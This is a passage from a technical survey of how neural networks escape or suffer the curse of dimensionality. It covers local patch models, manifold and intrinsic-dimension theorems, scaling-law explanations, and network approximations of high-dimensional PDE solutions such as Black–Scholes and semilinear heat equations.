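Brendel and Bethge (2019) classified photographs using only small patches. Their model gives each patch of 33 × 33 pixels a score for every label and averages the scores over the image, ignoring how the patches are arranged. On ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 labels, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of test images. Much of the task can therefore be done by a sum of functions of 1,089 pixels each, although an image has about 50,000. This is direct evidence of local parts,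 but 1,089 inputs are still far too many for the classical rates to be useful, so escaping the curse would require further structure within each patch.

Poggio's 2026 essay proposes a test for transformers. If the parts have few inputs, most weights in the feed-forward layers should be removable, and the number each neuron needs should not grow with the layer's width. Poggio cites reports of models that keep working with up to 99% of their weights removed. But a percentage measured at one width doesn't settle whether that number grows. Removing 99% of a neuron's 10,000 input weights leaves 100, and the prediction is that 100 would still be enough at a width of 100,000.

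The prediction also doesn't follow from efficient computability, though the essay claims it does. A sum of 10,000 numbers is easy to compute and can be split into additions with two inputs each, but a neuron that computes it has 10,000 nonzero weights. A failed test would therefore be evidence against parts with few inputs per neuron, but not against the computability theorem.

Researchers can also look for parts inside trained networks. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) lists methods that group neurons by their connections or isolate a subnetwork for a particular subtask. Danhofer and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas before arriving at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation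 of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the intermediate result determined the output in this case. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A decomposition found inside a network describes how that network does the task, and the same task may have many other decompositions. A model whose parts each take few inputs may also fit well for a reason other than the structure of the task. For example, neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the patches that occur in practice may fill only a small part of the space of possible patches, and a model could do well on them even if the function it has to learn has no simple parts.

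## Data lying near a low-dimensional set

Real inputs fill only a small part of the space that contains them. Suppose a camera at a fixed distance photographs a rigid object from every side, in unchanging light. Each photograph has thousands of pixels, but three angles determine all of them. The manifold hypothesis holds that real high-dimensional data lie on or near such low-dimensional sets. This is an assumption about the inputs, so the target needs only ordinary smoothness and doesn't have to be made of low-dimensional parts. In the theorems below, the intrinsic dimension of the data, written $d^*$, replaces $d$ in the exponent.

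### Cover, flatten, approximate and glue

A manifold of dimension $d^*$ is a set that looks like flat $d^*$-dimensional space near each of its points. A smooth curve has $d^*=1$ and the surface of a ball has $d^*=2$. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) constructs a network that approximates a function with $s$ derivatives on such a set.

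1. Cover the manifold with balls. Their radius must be less than half the reach, which is the largest distance $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. Sharp bends make the reach small, and so do two sheets that almost touch.
2. Flatten the piece of manifold inside each ball by projecting it onto the tangent plane at the centre. This gives every point $d^*$ coordinates. The projection is linear, so one layer computes it exactly.
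3. Split $f$ into a sum of smooth pieces, each of which is zero outside one ball. In the flat coordinates each piece is a function of $d^*$ variables, and local Taylor polynomials approximate it at the classical rate for that many variables.
4. Glue the patches together. A point outside a ball may project to the same place as a point inside it, so a further subnetwork computes the squared distance from $x$ to each centre and applies a steep ramp that switches off the wrong patches. The output is the sum of the rest.

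For a uniform error of $\varepsilon$, the network has of order

$$\varepsilon^{-d^*/s}\log\tfrac1\varepsilon+d\log\tfrac1\varepsilon+d\log d$$

parameters. If training finds the exact minimiser of the training error over sparse networks of the right size, the expected squared error after $n$ noisy samples is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d^*)}\log^3n$. For $s=2$ and $d^*=10$, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, ignoring logarithms, whether the images have 784 pixels or a million. Petersen and Zech give a shorter proof of the approximation result along the same lines.

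Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, reached the same rates by splitting the problem into a map from $x$ to local coordinates and a function that computes $f$ from them. The proof allows curved coordinate maps and keeps all weights between $-1$ and 1. But the network also has to approximate each curved map, which is a function of all $d$ inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that the proof therefore needs coordinate maps with about $sd/d^*$ derivatives, a requirement that linear projections avoid. For $d=784$, $d^*=13$ and $s=2$, the maps need 121 derivatives.

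### Sets too rough to flatten

Some sets have no tangent planes. The Koch curve, for example, is a fractal shaped like the edge of a snowflake, with corners at every scale. One can still measure the dimension of such a set by counting the small cubes needed to cover it. If the number of cubes of side $\gamma$ grows like $\gamma^{-d^*}$ as $\gamma$ shrinks, the set has Minkowski dimension $d^*$. Shrinking the cubes by a factor of 3 multiplies the count for the Koch curve by 4, so its dimension is $\log4/\log3\approx1.26$.

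Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that networks reach the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d^*)}$, up to logarithms, for any $d^*$ above the Minkowski dimension of the set containing the data. Their construction skips the flattening step. The network stores a Taylor polynomial in all $d$ variables for each cube that meets the set and ignores the empty cubes. Neighbouring cubes overlap slightly in the network. To correct for this, they sort the cubes into groups whose members lie well apart, add the outputs within each group, and take the maximum over the groups. This keeps the depth fixed as the error shrinks, whereas correcting one cube at a time would make the network ever deeper. They also proved that no method can improve the exponent over all such sets and functions.

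### Low dimension and composition together

In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (February 2026), Nagler and Langer prove a theorem that combines this assumption with the compositional one. As in the earlier theorems on composition, the functions are built in stages. But here the dimension of each part is the Minkowski dimension of the set of values that actually reach it, which may be far below its number of inputs.

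Suppose the data have dimension 13 and an early stage computes 1,000 features from them. Under the older theorems, a part that reads all 1,000 features counts as a function of 1,000 variables. But a Lipschitz map cannot raise the Minkowski dimension, so the features still fill a set of dimension at most 13. A part that reads only two features has dimension at most 2. If part $i$ has smoothness $s_i\geq1$ and dimension $d_i$, the part with the largest ratio $d_i/s_i$ sets the rate, and with its values of $s$ and $d$ the squared error is of order

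$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{2s}{2s+d}} .$$

The combination helps most when the parts with many dimensions are very smooth. If a linear map reduces the 13-dimensional data to three numbers, and a function with two derivatives is applied to those numbers, the exponent is $4/7$. Treating the whole as a function with two derivatives on a 13-dimensional set gives only $4/17$.

Errors still multiply from stage to stage. With $\ell$ stages and parts whose size and derivatives are at most $C$, the proof approximates the first parts more accurately than the whole by a factor of $\ell(C+1)^\ell$, which is 10,240 for ten stages and $C=1$. If the hardest part has $d=13$ and $s=2$, the product of width and depth must then grow by a factor of about $10^{13}$. Nagler and Langer add that the constants in such theorems, which they do not track, typically grow exponentially with dimension.

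### Where the number of inputs comes back

Even a simple manifold can need millions of patches. The unit sphere of dimension 20 has reach 1, so the patches must have radius below $1/2$. Comparing areas shows that covering the sphere takes more than 20 million of them. A manifold of the same volume with half the reach needs patches half as wide, which multiplies their number by about $2^{20}$, or a million. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains, with $d^*$ in place of $d$.

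A cleverer construction could not remove this dependence on the manifold's dimension $d^*$. Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, measure the size of a family of functions by its pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of points at which members of the family can pass above or below chosen heights in every combination. For functions with one bounded derivative on the manifold, a family of pseudo-dimension $p$ has a worst-case error of at least a constant times $(p+\log p)^{-1/d^*}$ once $p$ is large. The constant depends on the manifold's dimension, curvature and volume but not on the space around it.

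The upper bounds do contain $d$. *Low dimensional approximation and generalization of multivariate functions on smooth manifolds* (Labate and Shi, 2024) compares the constants in earlier bounds for functions with at most one derivative. Converted to numbers of parameters, the factors involving $d$ are of order $d\log d$ for Chen and colleagues, $d^3$ for Schmidt-Hieber and $d^{\,d^*}$ for Nakada and Imaizumi. All three are polynomial in $d$ for fixed $d^*$, but with $d=784$ and $d^*=13$ the last is about $4\times10^{37}$.

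Labate and Shi remove $d$ from everything except the first layer. They use a linear map to reduce the number of coordinates to an effective dimension $d_e$ while nearly preserving all distances on the manifold, and they approximate the function in the new coordinates. The exponent then contains $d_e$ instead of $d^*$, and for a unit sphere $d_e$ is about $19{,}872\,d^*$. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with this factor $d_e$ is smaller than the number of inputs only if $d^*$ is at most 7. They consider the bound useful only when $d$ is far larger than $d^*$, and expect a finer proof to improve the factor.

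Noise can also bring back the dependence on $d$. If every coordinate of a data point may be off by up to $\delta$, the data fill a thin layer of full dimension $d$ around the manifold. Nagler and Langer show that this matters only when the target error $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their theorem needs a bound on the number of covering cubes only at the scale $\varepsilon^{1/s}$, and as long as this scale is at least $3\delta$, covering the layer takes about as few cubes as covering the manifold. For $s=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the low-dimensional rate holds down to an error of about 0.0009, up to constants.

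Noise does even less harm if the target function $f$ does not depend on it. Schmidt-Hieber adds to the manifold any number of extra inputs that do not affect $f$. The combined set can have Minkowski dimension $d$, yet the number of parameters grows with the same exponent as before, because the network can drop the extra inputs in its first layer. In an experiment consistent with this, Nakada and Imaizumi trained networks on 100 to 500 MNIST digits. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.20}$ on the original images and as $n^{-0.16}$ after they added 100-dimensional random noise. If the noise had raised the dimension from 13 to 113, the exponent given by the formula for $s=2$ would have fallen to a seventh of its value. However, the range of sample sizes is narrow, and they discarded the two worst of ten runs.

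### Nearest neighbours adapt too

Networks are not the only method that benefits from a low intrinsic dimension. The $k$-nearest-neighbour method predicts $f(x)$ by averaging the outputs of the $k$ training points closest to $x$. Suppose that $f$ is Lipschitz and that the data spread evenly over a set of dimension $d^*$. A ball of radius $r$ then holds a share of the data of order $r^{d^*}$, so the $k$ nearest points lie within a distance of about $(k/n)^{1/d^*}$. The squared error is of order

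$$\Big(\frac kn\Big)^{2/d^*}+\frac1k ,$$

where the first term comes from using points other than $x$ and the second from the noise. The two balance at $k=n^{2/(2+d^*)}$, which gives the rate $n^{-2/(2+d^*)}$. Networks have the same rate for $s=1$. The method uses only distances between points and never needs to find the manifold.

Kpotufe proved a result of this kind for nearest neighbours in 2011, and Kpotufe and Garg extended it to kernel regression, which averages all outputs with weights that decrease with distance. Bickel and Li had shown in 2007 that fitting a linear function near each point adapts to the dimension of a manifold when $s=2$.

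Nakada and Imaizumi argue that neural networks adapt to a broader range of data than nearest neighbours and kernel methods, because the results they cite for those methods require smooth manifolds or fairly evenly spread data. In their simulations with five inputs and up to 300 samples, networks also had lower errors than both methods. But comparing published guarantees cannot show that the other methods fail on rough sets. Kulkarni and Posner had already used covering numbers in 1995 to bound the error of nearest neighbours without assuming evenly spread data. The clearer advantage of networks is that they can exploit any amount of smoothness in the target function, while nearest neighbours gain nothing from smoothness beyond $s=1$.

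The manifold hypothesis does not fully explain how well neural networks classify images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels labels fewer than half of the test images correctly, while good networks label more than 95% correctly. The data have the same intrinsic dimension in both cases, so low intrinsic dimension alone cannot account for the difference.

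### A curve that no practical method can learn

The rates above also assume that training finds the best network. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) conclude that a low intrinsic dimension does not make that search feasible, even for data on a curve.

The curve lies in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and visits its corners in the order of a Gray code, a list of all $d$-bit strings in which consecutive strings differ in one bit. With rounded turns, the curve has dimension 1 and bounded curvature, but it passes through exponentially many regions of the cube. Points drawn from it look almost like random strings of bits. The target is a parity function, which indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. A shallow ReLU network with a number of neurons proportional to $d$ can represent this function.

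The theorem covers algorithms that learn about the data only through averages, each accurate to within some tolerance $t$. Gradient descent is roughly of this type, since a gradient is an average over the data. Two different parity functions are uncorrelated on random bits, so each average rules out few candidates. Any such algorithm needs at least on the order of $t^2\,2^{d^{\,c}}$ averages for some $c>0$. Kiani and colleagues prove a similar result for every efficient algorithm, under an assumption from cryptography.

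The result is compatible with the fast rate for $d^*=1$ because the curve is exponentially long, which makes the number of patches, and therefore the constant, exponential in $d$. The result holds as long as the reach grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the length of the cube's diagonal. If the reach grows faster, the curve cannot fold back on itself many times inside the cube, so its length is at most polynomial in $d$.

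Learning becomes feasible if polynomially many samples come close to nearly every point of the manifold. The proof uses a predictor that copies the output of the nearest sample, rather than a trained network. This is accurate enough because a target network of fixed depth with polynomially bounded weights has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ that is polynomial in $d$. On a manifold of moderate size, the method needs about $(\Lambda/\varepsilon)^{d^*}$ samples. This number is polynomial for fixed $d^*$, but it is already $10^{26}$ for $\Lambda=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d^*=13$.

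In experiments, networks learned targets on a 10-dimensional sphere from 1,000 samples, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding input space. They failed to learn targets on the folded curve once $d$ was large, even with fresh data at every training step. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data lie between these extremes, with a dimension that varies from place to place.

### Measuring the dimension of images

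The most common estimates use distances between data points. If the data have dimension $d^*$ near a point $x$, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^{d^*}$. Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The logarithm of $T_k/T_j$, averaged over $j<k$, then has an expected value of $1/d^*$, which suggests the estimate

$$\hat d=\Big(\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\Big)^{-1}.$$

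Levina and Bickel (2004) proposed a maximum likelihood estimator of intrinsic dimension that uses the distances from each data point to its $k$ nearest neighbors. Pope and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied it to standard image datasets, combining the values from all images. As $k$ rose from 3 to 20, the estimate rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. They also made artificial images with a generative network whose number of free inputs they controlled. Classifiers needed more samples as the intrinsic dimension grew, while the number of pixels made little difference.

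Other methods give very different estimates. On MNIST, Nakada and Imaizumi obtained 13 from a version of the neighbour method, 29 from the shapes of small simplices, and 37 from local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which nearby points vary. Kiani and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to a clean image, the model's corrections point back towards the data, so they span the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is the manifold's dimension. Their estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. For one class of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, the estimate was 596 out of a possible 784.

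The estimates probably disagree partly because they measure the data at different scales. At $d^*=43$, a point's 20th neighbour is only about 4.5% farther away than its third, so the neighbour method measures the data at the typical distance between different images. The diffusion model generates samples arbitrarily close to one image, where small variations in a stroke add many directions. The diffusion estimate also describes the distribution the model has learned, which may differ from the real one.

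The table shows the rate $n^{-4/(4+d^*)}$ for $s=2$, calculated from these estimates with a constant of 1, for 50,000 MNIST images and 1.2 million ImageNet images.

| Dataset and method | $d^*$ | Factor in $n$ that halves the squared error | Squared error by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbour distances, $k=3$ | 7 | 6.7 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, neighbour distances, $k=20$ | 13 | 19 | 0.08 |
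| MNIST, local principal components | 37 | 1,200 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, diffusion model, digit 2 | 120 | 2.1 billion | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, neighbour distances, $k=3$ | 26 | 180 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, neighbour distances, $k=20$ | 43 | 3,400 | 0.30 |

Always answering $1/2$ for a yes-or-no label coded as 0 or 1 gives a squared error of 0.25. At $d^*=43$ the formula gives a larger error, and reaching 0.01 would take about $3\times10^{23}$ images. Yet the winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition had the correct label among its top five guesses for all but 2.25% of images. The true constants could raise or lower the values in the last column, but they don't affect the factors in the third. Replacing 784 by 13 reduces the number of images required for MNIST from impossible to moderate. For ImageNet, low dimension with two derivatives is not enough, and the target would need more smoothness or some further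 structure.

### Scaling laws as evidence

As language models and image classifiers grow, their loss often falls as a power of the number of parameters, $N^{-\alpha}$. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the intrinsic dimension determines the exponent. Their argument uses the classical approximation rate for $s=2$ with $d^*$ in place of $d$. The error is then of order $N^{-2/d^*}$, and the loss is of order the error squared, so

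$$\alpha\approx\frac4{d^*} .$$

If the target is simpler than a general function with two derivatives, $\alpha$ can be larger, so the argument really predicts $\alpha\ge4/d^*$.

They tested the formula by training student networks to imitate random teacher networks. They varied $d^*$ by changing the number of inputs the teacher used, and the measured exponents followed the formula well. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language models, an exponent of 0.076 from earlier work implies $d^*\approx53$, but the measured dimension was considerably larger, so only the inequality held. They measured dimension in the last hidden layer of the trained networks, so their measurements reflect what a network has learned as well as the data.

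The exponent is also uncertain. The value of 0.076 comes from fitting a pure power law to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a power law plus a constant, which represents the loss that no model can remove, and found an exponent of 0.34 for the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan's formula would then give text a dimension of 12 instead of 53.

More recent explanations do not assume a manifold. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) start from the observation that language models represent far more features than their layers have dimensions, so the vectors for different features overlap. In a space of $w$ dimensions, the typical squared overlap is of order $1/w$. This leads to a loss of order $1/w$, and several families of open models roughly follow this scaling. If depth grows in proportion to width, $N$ is of order $w^3$ and the exponent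 in $N$ is about $1/3$, close to the 0.34 of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, predict how the loss falls with the amount of training text, using two measurable properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance $r$ between them, roughly as $r^{-b}$. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the model sees more context, with a remainder of order $r^{-g}$ after $r$ tokens. In a text of $n$ tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about $n^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect real correlations only up to a distance of order $n^{1/(2b)}$. If it makes full use of the context up to that distance and none beyond, the loss above its limit is of order

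$$n^{-g/(2b)} .$$

With $b=1$ and $g=0.3$, for example, the exponent is 0.15. The formula has no free parameters, and it matched the measured exponents for two types of language model on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text. Some of the same researchers had earlier derived similar laws for synthetic hierarchical data. The evidence so far comes from small models, and $g$ is hard to measure independently because estimating the uncertainty at long contexts requires a well-trained model.

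## Solutions of high-dimensional differential equations

For images and text, nobody knows the target function, so any assumption about its class is partly a guess. A differential equation defines its solution, and one can derive the solution's properties from the equation. This setting has the most explicit theorems on networks and the curse of dimensionality. They bound the number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ by

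$$N\le C\,d^{\,p}\,\varepsilon^{-q},$$

where $C$, $p$ and $q$ depend on neither $d$ nor $\varepsilon$. Approximating these solutions is therefore tractable in the number of parameters. The proofs can track the dependence on $d$ because they turn a Monte Carlo simulation into a network, and the error of a Monte Carlo average depends on the variance of what one averages.

### Averaging over random paths

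Grohs, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *A proof that artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality*, proved such a theorem for the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the value of financial options. An option pays an amount $\varphi$ that depends on the prices of $d$ assets on a fixed date. Let $u(t,x)$ be its value when the current prices are $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ and the time left is $t$. In the simplest case, the prices fluctuate independently with volatilities $\beta_i$ and no drift, and then

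$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\beta_i^2x_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x_i^2},\qquad u(0,x)=\varphi(x).$$

The proof has four steps.

1. The Feynman–Kac formula writes the solution as an expected value, $u(T,x)=\mathbb E[\varphi(X)]$, where $X$ is the end point of a random price path of length $T$ that starts at $x$.
2. In this model, the same noise moves every starting point by the same affine map. So $X=Ax+b$, with a random matrix $A$ and a random vector $b$ that do not depend on $x$.
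3. Draw $M$ independent pairs $(A_i,b_i)$ and average the payoffs $\varphi(A_ix+b_i)$. At each $x$, the root-mean-square error is the standard deviation of one payoff divided by $\sqrt M$. As in Barron's proof, at least one draw is this good over the whole distribution of $x$.
4. Place $M$ copies of a network for $\varphi$ side by side. The first layer absorbs the maps $A_ix+b_i$, and the output layer takes the average.

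Barron's sampling requires the Fourier transform of the target, whereas here the equation itself supplies the distribution to sample from.

### An option on the best of 128 assets

Suppose the option pays the amount by which the highest of $d$ prices exceeds a fixed price $K$, or nothing if none does:

$$\varphi(x)=\max\big(0,\;\max(x_1,\dots,x_d)-K\big).$$

A ReLU network can compute this payoff exactly, because $\max(a,b)=\sigma(a-b)+\sigma(b)-\sigma(-b)$. For $d=128$, comparing the prices in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes 127 comparisons of three neurons each. With one more neuron for the payoff, the network has 382 neurons and 1,017 nonzero parameters. A fully connected network that compares the prices one after another has many more parameters if zeros are counted. *Efficient Approximation of High-dimensional Functions With Neural Networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek,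 2019) gives an exact formula for the number of parameters such a network needs to compute the maximum alone. The number is 2.8 million for $d=128$ and never exceeds $2d^3$.

The number of paths needed depends on the variance of the payoff. This example assumes independent prices with a volatility of 20% a year, one year until the payoff, and current prices of at most 1. A small change in the noise affects the payoff only through the asset with the highest price. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds a variance by the average squared slope with respect to the noise, therefore gives a variance of at most 0.134. About 1,340 paths are then enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.01, and the complete network has about 1.4 million nonzero parameters. For 1,024 assets, the same calculation gives about 1,700 paths and 14 million parameters.

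For this option, the general theorem of Grohs and colleagues bounds the number of nonzero parameters by a constant times a power of $d$ times $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Counting every weight of a fully connected network, including the zeros, changes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, because there are on the order of $M^2$ possible connections between the $M$ copies, nearly all with weight zero.

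### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that networks of size polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can approximate the payoff $\varphi$. Any such theorem needs an assumption of this kind, because the solution barely differs from $\varphi$ when $T$ is small, so small networks can't approximate the solution if they can't approximate the payoff. Cheridito and colleagues show which functions qualify by building them from a catalogue of parts: Lipschitz functions of one variable, sums, maxima and products. As with other compositional functions, the bound includes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

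Step 2 requires the drift and volatility to be affine functions of $x$. For other equations, one can simulate each path in small time steps and build a network that reproduces each time step. Jentzen, Salimova and Welti did this in 2018 for nonlinear drift and constant volatility.

The drift and volatility must also have size at most $c(1+|x|)$, with the same $c$ in every dimension, where the size of the volatility matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This condition excludes even the heat equation $\partial u/\partial t=\frac12\Delta u$, where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2u/\partial x_i^2$. Its volatility matrix is the identity, which has size $\sqrt d$. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with $c^2T$, so setting $c=\sqrt d$ would make the bound grow exponentially with $d$. The exclusion comes from the assumptions of this theorem, and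 a later theorem on nonlinear equations covers the heat equation.

The constant $C$ is large even when it does not depend on $d$. For the volatility and time span in the example, the formula in the proof gives a $C$ above $10^{27}$, although by direct count, 1.4 million parameters are enough.

### A simulation in the form of a network

These theorems state that a good network exists. For the Black–Scholes equation, the proof also shows how to build one without training, by simulating the paths and writing the maps $A_i$ and $b_i$ into the first layer. By Markov's inequality, at least half of all draws give a network whose squared error is at most twice the average.

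But evaluating this network at a point takes as much computation as averaging the payoff over 1,340 stored paths. The simulation can value the option at one set of prices without the network, and it already escapes the curse of dimensionality. A trained network would be useful if it were much smaller than the simulation, or if it could be trained once and then used for many evaluations. The theorem guarantees neither, since its network is as large as the simulation and its proof does not cover training.

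### Nonlinear equations

For nonlinear equations, simulation is harder, because the solution appears inside its own expected value. A semilinear heat equation adds a term $f(u)$ to the heat equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac12\Delta u+f(u),\qquad u(0,x)=g(x).$$

Its solution satisfies

$$u(t,x)=\mathbb E\Big[g(x+W_t)+\int_0^tf\big(u(t-r,\,x+W_r)\big)\,dr\Big],$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Picard iteration starts with $u_0=0$ and repeatedly puts the latest approximation into the right-hand side. If $f$ is Lipschitz, this converges quickly. The difficulty is the cost of the averages. With $M$ paths per average, one value of $u_k$ needs $M$ values of $u_{k-1}$, each of which needs $M$ values of $u_{k-2}$, so the total is of order $M^k$ while the error stays near $1/\sqrt M$. Five rounds with 10,000 paths each would take $10^{20}$ paths.

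Multilevel Picard iteration spends this effort better. It splits the nonlinear term into

$$f(u_{k-1})=f(u_0)+\sum_{l=1}^{k-1}\big[f(u_l)-f(u_{l-1})\big]$$

and averages term $l$ over $M^{k-l}$ paths. The early terms are cheap, so they get many paths. The late terms are expensive, but successive approximations differ little by then, so a few paths are enough. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality in the numerical approximation* (2018) gave an early analysis of the method's error and cost. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the error at a single point after $k$ rounds is at most a factor polynomial in $d$ times

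$$\frac{e^{M/2}(1+2LT)^k}{M^{k/2}} .$$

The amount of computation grows like $(cM)^k$ for a fixed $c$. With $k=M$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes computation of order $\varepsilon^{-2-\delta}$ for every $\delta>0$, times a power of $d$.

Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues (2019), in *A proof that rectified deep neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality*, turned this scheme into a network. With the random draws fixed, the approximation consists of shifts of $x$, copies of $g$ and $f$, and sums, all of which a deep ReLU network can reproduce. If networks of polynomial size approximate $g$, then a network with at most $C\,d^{\,p}\varepsilon^{-q}$ parameters approximates $u(T,\cdot)$ on the unit cube with a mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. The result covers the heat equation, which is the case $f=0$.

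A dimension-free bound can still require a very large number of paths. For $LT=0.1$ and $k=M=8$, the expression above equals 0.06, and averaging $g$ alone takes $8^8$, or about 17 million, paths. For $LT=1$, the expression first falls below 1 at $k=M=25$, where averaging $g$ takes about $9\times10^{34}$ paths.

Later work extends these results to other equations and architectures. *Multilevel Picard approximations overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2024) covers nonlinear terms that also depend on the gradient of $u$. *Residual neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for semilinear heat equations* (2026) covers residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input.

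The method can fail when the nonlinear term depends on the gradient. Hutzenthaler and Nguyen (2025), in *Full history recursive multilevel Picard approximations suffer from the curse of dimensionality*, study a control problem in which the nonlinear term is

$$\Big(\sum_{j=2}^d\Big|\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_j}\Big|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

and the final value is $|x_1|$. The solution depends only on $x_1$, so all the derivatives in the sum are zero. But the method estimates each of them from random paths, with a small error. The combined length of $d-1$ such errors grows like $\sqrt d$, and every further round can multiply it by $\sqrt d$ again. They prove that with $k$ rounds, the error grows faster than $d^{\,p}$ for every $p<k/2$. Higher accuracy takes more rounds, so no single power of $d$ is enough.

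Earlier proofs avoided this problem by assuming that the nonlinear term has a bounded Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. In the counterexample, that constant is $\sqrt{d-1}$, although it is 1 in the Euclidean norm. The result concerns only the algorithm. The solution is a function of one variable, so a small network can approximate it easily.

### Equations with Barron data

Another way to prove that networks can represent a solution is to show that the equation keeps it inside a function class with good rates. Suppose the starting function of the heat equation is a Barron function, $g(x)=\mathbb E[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)]$. Averaging over the random paths gives

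$$u(T,x)=\mathbb E\big[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b+\sqrt T\,w\cdot Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal vector. This is again an average of neurons, with randomly shifted offsets. The average size of $w\cdot Z$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|w|$, so the bound on the weights grows by a factor of at most $1+\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, or 1.8 for $T=1$, in every dimension. Weinan E and Stephan Wojtowytsch used explicit formulas of this kind in 2020 to show that solutions of several equations stay in Barron spaces.

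Elliptic equations describe steady states and have no time variable. Solving $-\Delta u+u=f$ on the whole space divides the wave of frequency $\omega$ in $f$ by $1+|\omega|^2$, so Barron's constant for $u$ is no larger than the one for $f$. No such formula is available if the coefficients vary with $x$. Chen, Lu and Lu (2021) solved that case by iteration, starting from coefficients and a right-hand side in Barron spaces. Each step multiplies the Barron norm by at most a polynomial in $d$, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The bound is therefore polynomial in $d$ at any fixed error, but it falls short of tractability because the power of $d$ rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

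E and Wojtowytsch also gave examples in which the solution leaves the class. A boundary can cause this even for very simple data. Take Laplace's equation $\Delta u=0$ on the half-plane $y>0$ with boundary values $\max(0,x)$, a single ReLU neuron. In polar coordinates $(r,\theta)$, a solution is

$$u=x\Big(1-\frac\theta\pi\Big)-\frac y\pi\log r .$$

Directly above the origin, $u=-(y/\pi)\log y$, and its slope grows without bound as $y$ approaches 0. Every function in the ReLU variation space is Lipschitz, so $u$ is not a Barron function. Networks can still approximate it well because it depends on only two variables.

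Random paths can also be used to solve equations with boundary conditions. For Laplace's equation, the solution at $x$ is the average boundary value at the point where a Brownian path from $x$ first leaves the region. The walk-on-spheres method simulates this path in large jumps, each to a random point on the largest sphere centered at the current point that fits inside the region. *Walk-on-Spheres Monte Carlo and deep neural network approximations of elliptic PDEs* (2026) applies this method to equations with drift and killing, where a path may also end inside the region. A network that simulates the walk has to compute the distance to the boundary at every jump, so the region's shape must be simple enough for the network to do so.

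### Learning the whole solution operator

Each network discussed so far solves one equation with fixed data. Engineers often want the solution operator, which maps any starting function or coefficient to the corresponding solution. Its input is a function, which a finite list of numbers cannot fully describe, so the curse of dimensionality is more severe.

The bump argument shows this even for functionals, which take a function and return one number. Let the inputs be the Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ with constant 1, and measure the distance between two of them by their largest gap. As in the bit count for Lipschitz functions, we can place 50 pyramids of height 0.01 side by side, each pointing up or down, which gives $2^{50}$ inputs that are at least 0.02 apart. Around each of these inputs, give the functional a bump of height 0.01 with either sign. The resulting functionals are all Lipschitz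 with constant 1, and describing one of them to within an error below 0.01 takes at least $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, bits. For an error below 0.005, it takes at least $2^{100}$ bits. The number of bits grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, even though the inputs are functions of a single variable.

Samuel Lanthaler and Andrew Stuart proved in 2023 that smoothness does not remove this growth. For any number of derivatives $s$, there are operators with $s$ derivatives for which the standard architectures need at least

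$$\exp\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}\big)$$

parameters. The constants $c,\gamma>0$ depend on $s$ and on the set of input functions. They call this the curse of parametric complexity.

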